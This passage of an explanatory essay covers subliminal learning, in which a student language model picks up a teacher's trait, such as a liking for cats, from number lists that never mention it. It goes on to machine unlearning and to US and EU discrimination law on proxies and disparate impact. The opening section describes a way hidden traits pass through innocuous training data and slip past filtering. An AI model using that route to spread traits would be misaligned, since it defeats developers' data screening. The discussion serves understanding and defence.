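Filtering depends on recognising what to remove. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where there seemed to be nothing to recognise. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers train a student model on these lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

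Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappears when the student and teacher come from different base models. Some algebra shows why. Take a teacher that began as an exact copy of the student and acquired its trait through a small change Δ in its weights. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on number lists respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of

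JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ and get

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Unless the change has no effect at all on the number lists, imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights partly in the direction that produced the love of cats. A student from another base model has different weights, and the same change in a given weight does something else there. Its J is different, so nothing guarantees that imitating the numbers will also bring over the trait.

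Subliminal learning differs from an ordinary proxy because it depends on how the student model is built. Inhalers are prescribed for asthma, so a decision tree, a regression or a neural network can each learn that a prescription indicates asthma. The teacher's numbers have no such connection with cats. They carry a trace of the teacher's weights, which produces a preference for cats only in a model built in nearly the same way. A developer can therefore avoid the effect by using a student from a different family, whereas changing the type of model does not remove a proxy.

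Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. If that is correct, the danger depends on how developers train the student. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

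### Unlearning a record does not remove an effect

If a model has already learned from documents that its developer wants to remove, the safest remedy is to retrain it without them, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model, with the goal of making it behave as if the documents had never been in its training data.

That would be the right remedy for the memorised patient notes, because the information about each patient comes from that patient's own records. It does not help with a pattern that many records share. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 asthmatics in the imaginary hospital ask it to remove their records, and they are typical of the rest. Even perfect unlearning leaves 900 asthmatics with the same 6% death rate. In the model without an asthma column, the remaining patients with a prescription are 810 asthmatics and 450 others.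 Their predicted risk rises only from 8.0% to 8.1%, so a new patient with an inhaler still gets a falsely low risk.

The hospital can remove the effect only by deleting the records of every patient with asthma, which it can find because its table has an asthma column. A language model's training data has no such column for sex or dialect, so the developer would have to find every document that contains any trace of either.

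## Does the law ask for deletion or for equal results?

An organisation that wants to remove the effect of race or sex from a model must also obey discrimination law, which contains two ideas that can conflict. Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating people worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Deleting the variable is the simplest defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but the model can still have a disparate impact.

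### One bank under both rules

Imagine a bank that receives 1,000 applications for personal loans, 800 from white people and 200 from Black people. Its model does not use race. The bank approves 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, 570 people in all.

Someone who claims disparate treatment has to show that race was a reason for the bank's decisions. Since the model does not take race as an input, they usually have to prove that the bank chose other inputs, such as postcodes, to exclude Black applicants.

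A discrimination claim is much easier to prove when a model uses the sensitive trait openly. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school where an employee wrote a program in the 1980s to imitate past admission decisions. He gave women and non-white applicants negative weights because this made the program's choices match the selectors'. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. Without those two weights, the discrimination would have been harder to prove, although other inputs could have carried part of the bias.

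A claim of disparate impact starts from the bank's 15-point gap instead. The bank can answer that its model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. It can still lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the need about as well with a smaller gap. Suppose a second model would approve 59% of the white applicants and 49% of the Black applicants. The bank would still make 570 loans, and if just as many borrowers would repay, it would struggle to defend the first model.

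Even this rule does not require equal results. If no model with a gap below 10 points predicts repayment nearly as well, the bank may use the second model despite its 10-point gap. But alternatives with smaller gaps are probably common. In Höltgen and Oliver's tests, a change that barely affected accuracy could remove most of a gap.

### Checking for discrimination requires the data

The bank can calculate these gaps only if it knows or can estimate its applicants' race. US credit rules forbid lenders from asking about race or sex in most cases. Mortgages are an exception, because regulators use the answers to look for discrimination. Editing and averaging out also need the variable, since the model has to train with it before anyone can remove its effect. A lender that neither collects nor estimates race therefore can't find out whether its model uses a stand-in for it.

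Its customers may not be able to find out either. Mukherjee and Chang note that proving disparate impact requires someone to sort customers into groups and compare their results. If a retailer deals only with anonymous AI agents, nobody can make that comparison, even if the retailer's practices are unfair. But anonymity also hides proxies such as addresses and spending records. A lender that deletes race but keeps those proxies has a model that can still discriminate, and no direct record of race that would reveal it.

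### American federal law since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their own rules and choose which cases to bring. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. One of the agency's reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, was that these cases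 effectively make companies decide by race.

The most important change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, this regulation had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and states that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait.

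The intent requirement excludes most of the effect that remains after deletion, because training produces stand-ins for race without anyone intending it. Under the new rule, the bank's model is probably acceptable once race is removed, no matter how much the remaining inputs reveal about it.

The rule may also discourage lenders from looking for proxies. A lender that finds a proxy for race and keeps it could be accused of using it on purpose. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined to put this in the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed.

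The CFPB argues that the credit law's wording does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as a ban on making housing "unavailable" because of race, but the credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. Opponents reply that the Court also allowed these claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that doesn't mention effects. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims were possible. Opponents also cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The report is good evidence of what the committee expected, but today's Supreme Court gives more weight to a law's text.

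Most of the roughly 64,500 comments to the CFPB opposed the change. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Both sides have until January 12, 2027 to submit written arguments. Two more organisations filed a separate suit in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). As of December 2026, the new rule applies, but its future is uncertain.

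Disparate impact remains part of American law. Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. A bank can therefore still face a federal disparate-impact claim over its mortgage model, but a similar claim over its credit-card model would have to overcome the CFPB's new reading of the law.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. Its complaint, described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), alleges that the rule lets a claimant rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and requires the lender to prove there was no less discriminatory alternative.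 The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. Two weeks later, the attorneys general of 14 states announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, as reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

### Insurers' algorithms in Colorado

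States regulate most American insurance, and in 2021 Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of predictive models and outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity. An insurer breaks the law if the data or model it uses correlates with race, sex, disability or another listed trait, the result is disproportionately negative for a group defined by that trait, and this result "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

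Intent doesn't matter under this test, so deleting the variable is no defence. But a gap can be lawful if differences in claims explain it. The wording doesn't settle what happens when a credit score predicts claims partly because it stands in for race. That part of its influence also correlates with losses, so an insurer could argue that the whole influence is reasonable, while a regulator could argue that only the score's own effect counts. Training the model with and without race would show how much money depends on the answer.

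In 2023, Colorado introduced rules on how life insurers must oversee their models, and in 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers. Under a 2023 draft rule on testing, life insurers would estimate race from names and addresses because racial data is scarce. If approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to examine individual inputs.

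### Diagnoses and genes in health insurance

American law treats health insurance differently. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers that sell plans to individuals and small businesses may not turn people away because of a diagnosis. They may vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and whether the plan covers one person or a family.

This goes much further than deleting the diagnosis, because it also excludes almost everything that could stand in for it. An insulin prescription or membership of an online support group cannot raise the price. Insurers lose most of their ability to predict a customer's costs, so the system uses diagnoses elsewhere, to move money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones. This gives insurers less reason to avoid sick customers.

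The list applies only to prices, but insurers can also influence who buys a plan by choosing which drugs to cover, how much patients must pay for them and where to advertise. A plan that charges patients a lot for HIV drugs will deter people with HIV, even though the insurer never looks at anyone's diagnosis.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids particular inputs, so Prince and Schwarcz are right to criticize it for allowing other stand-ins for genes. The Affordable Care Act largely solves this problem for the price of individual health plans by permitting only a short list of inputs. That list doesn't help job applicants, and the genetic act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, although some states restrict the use of genetic information there too.

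A hospital has more freedom when it predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Privacy law in the United States and the European Union lets hospitals use diagnoses to treat patients, so it gives them no general reason to delete asthma from the model.

### Indirect discrimination and unisex prices in Europe

EU law forbids indirect discrimination in employment and, for sex and ethnic origin, in access to goods and services. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". As in the American test, a practice is hard to defend if another would work equally well and do less harm.

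A proxy can also lead to a finding of direct discrimination. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high to read easily, but at a normal height in other districts. The company had sorted customers by district, not by ethnicity. The Court said this would still be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, it would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

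The Court went further in Test-Achats, a case about the use of sex in insurance pricing. A 2004 directive had required equal prices for men and women but let countries make exceptions when statistics showed that sex affected the risk. In March 2011, the Court struck down the exception because it had no time limit and so could defeat the goal of equal treatment. New contracts have had to use unisex prices since December 21, 2012.

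The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow inputs correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". One example is engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Insurers may also keep recording customers' sex for internal risk assessment.

The guidelines allow an insurer to use a real risk factor but don't settle how much weight it may have. In Lindholm and colleagues' invented health insurance data, smoking is a real risk factor. An insurer that deletes sex from its model and keeps smoking as an input therefore appears to follow the guidelines, although most of the extra charge for smoking is a proxy for sex.

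### European limits on using health and ethnic data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, health, religion and certain other traits, with listed exceptions. Sex is not one of these traits, so a European insurer can collect the data it needs to average out sex much more easily than the data it needs for ethnicity.

Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as American lenders do, does not avoid the prohibition. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) explains that the Court of Justice counts data as sensitive if someone can indirectly infer a sensitive trait from it. A postcode may therefore count when a company uses it to estimate ethnicity. The resulting estimate also counts, even if it is wrong. Other legal scholars want a narrower definition, because almost any data can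 reveal something sensitive when a company has enough of it. One proposal would count data only if the company intends to infer the trait from it, but that would still include surnames used to estimate ethnicity for a fairness check.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that price car insurance. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other companies and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

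In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and requiring only that the processing be "necessary". During negotiations in 2026, the Parliament and the member states' governments restored the word "strictly".

How much this word restricts companies depends on what alternatives they have. Papageorgiou compares using people's real ethnicity with estimating it, and asks which method is less intrusive, which works better and whether the burden is reasonable. Estimating may seem less intrusive, but estimates are often less accurate for some groups than for others, so a company that relied on them could miss the bias it was looking for. This is a good reason to treat a smaller set of data that people provide voluntarily as necessary.

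### Does using race to correct a model count as discrimination?

Suppose the imaginary bank collects data on its applicants' race and uses it to build a fairer model. Some lawyers would say the bank has committed the disparate treatment it was trying to avoid.

Their best argument is that if the bank switches models because of the racial gap, some white applicants lose loans because of their race. The second model approves eight more loans to Black applicants and eight fewer to white applicants than the first. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2009, after New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well enough. The CFPB quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in that case, in which he objects that disparate-impact rules often make employers base decisions on their racial outcomes.

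The best reply is that the first model was not neutral. If it gave some applicants higher scores because they resembled white borrowers, the correction only removes an advantage that came from race. The corrected model also doesn't use any applicant's race. In the New Haven decision, the Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races when designing a test, before anyone takes it. A bank that corrects a model before using it is in much the same position.

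Critics of the CFPB's rule add that its draft gave no examples of lenders who had considered race to avoid liability. They also argue that lending is not a competition for a fixed number of loans. That is often true, but it doesn't help the eight white applicants if the bank can fund only 570 loans.

The strength of these arguments depends on the method. Separate cut-offs for each group are the hardest to defend, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. Lipton and colleagues prefer this method on technical grounds, but Congress banned it for employment tests in 1991. Choosing between two models that don't use race treats similar applicants alike, but the bank makes that choice to change a racial result.

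Averaging out uses race more directly during training, but it doesn't aim at any particular result and can widen the gap. People who object to racial balancing should therefore find it easier to accept than a search for the model with the smallest gap. There is still a legal risk, because US credit rules forbid lenders from considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and a court could decide that this includes training. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this. In Europe, the AI Act's exception makes using ethnic data to correct a model easier to defend, but it does not permit lenders to treat applicants differently by ethnicity afterwards.

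### Banned proxies or tests of results?

Lawmakers can also forbid particular proxies. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, for example, do not let car insurers use credit scores. A regulator can check compliance with such a ban by reading the list of inputs, without anyone having to collect data on race.

But a list cannot cover combinations. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that finds a group of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. In this group, 90% have dark skin. Banning all three inputs would remove a lot of useful information, and the company's model might find another combination. They also describe Dutch insurers that charged customers more for car insurance if their apartment number included a letter. If such a category doesn't correlate with any protected trait, it can fall completely outside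 discrimination law, even if it is unfair.

Consumer groups and state attorneys general who opposed the CFPB's rule want to keep results as a legal test. They argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. A test of results can detect a harmful combination of inputs that nobody thought to ban. Lenders object that they could not tell in advance what would pass, because regulators have measured disparate impact in different ways. European companies face similar uncertainty. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the new rules require efforts to detect and reduce bias but do not specify a method.

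Testing is the better approach for complex models, because a list of banned inputs can't cover all the combinations such models can use. But finding a gap in results doesn't explain what caused it. To find out whether an input stands in for race or predicts repayment for other reasons, someone has to train a version of the model that includes race and compare the two. A law that requires testing should therefore also let companies or outside auditors hold the sensitive variable for that purpose, with limits on access and a duty to delete it afterwards.
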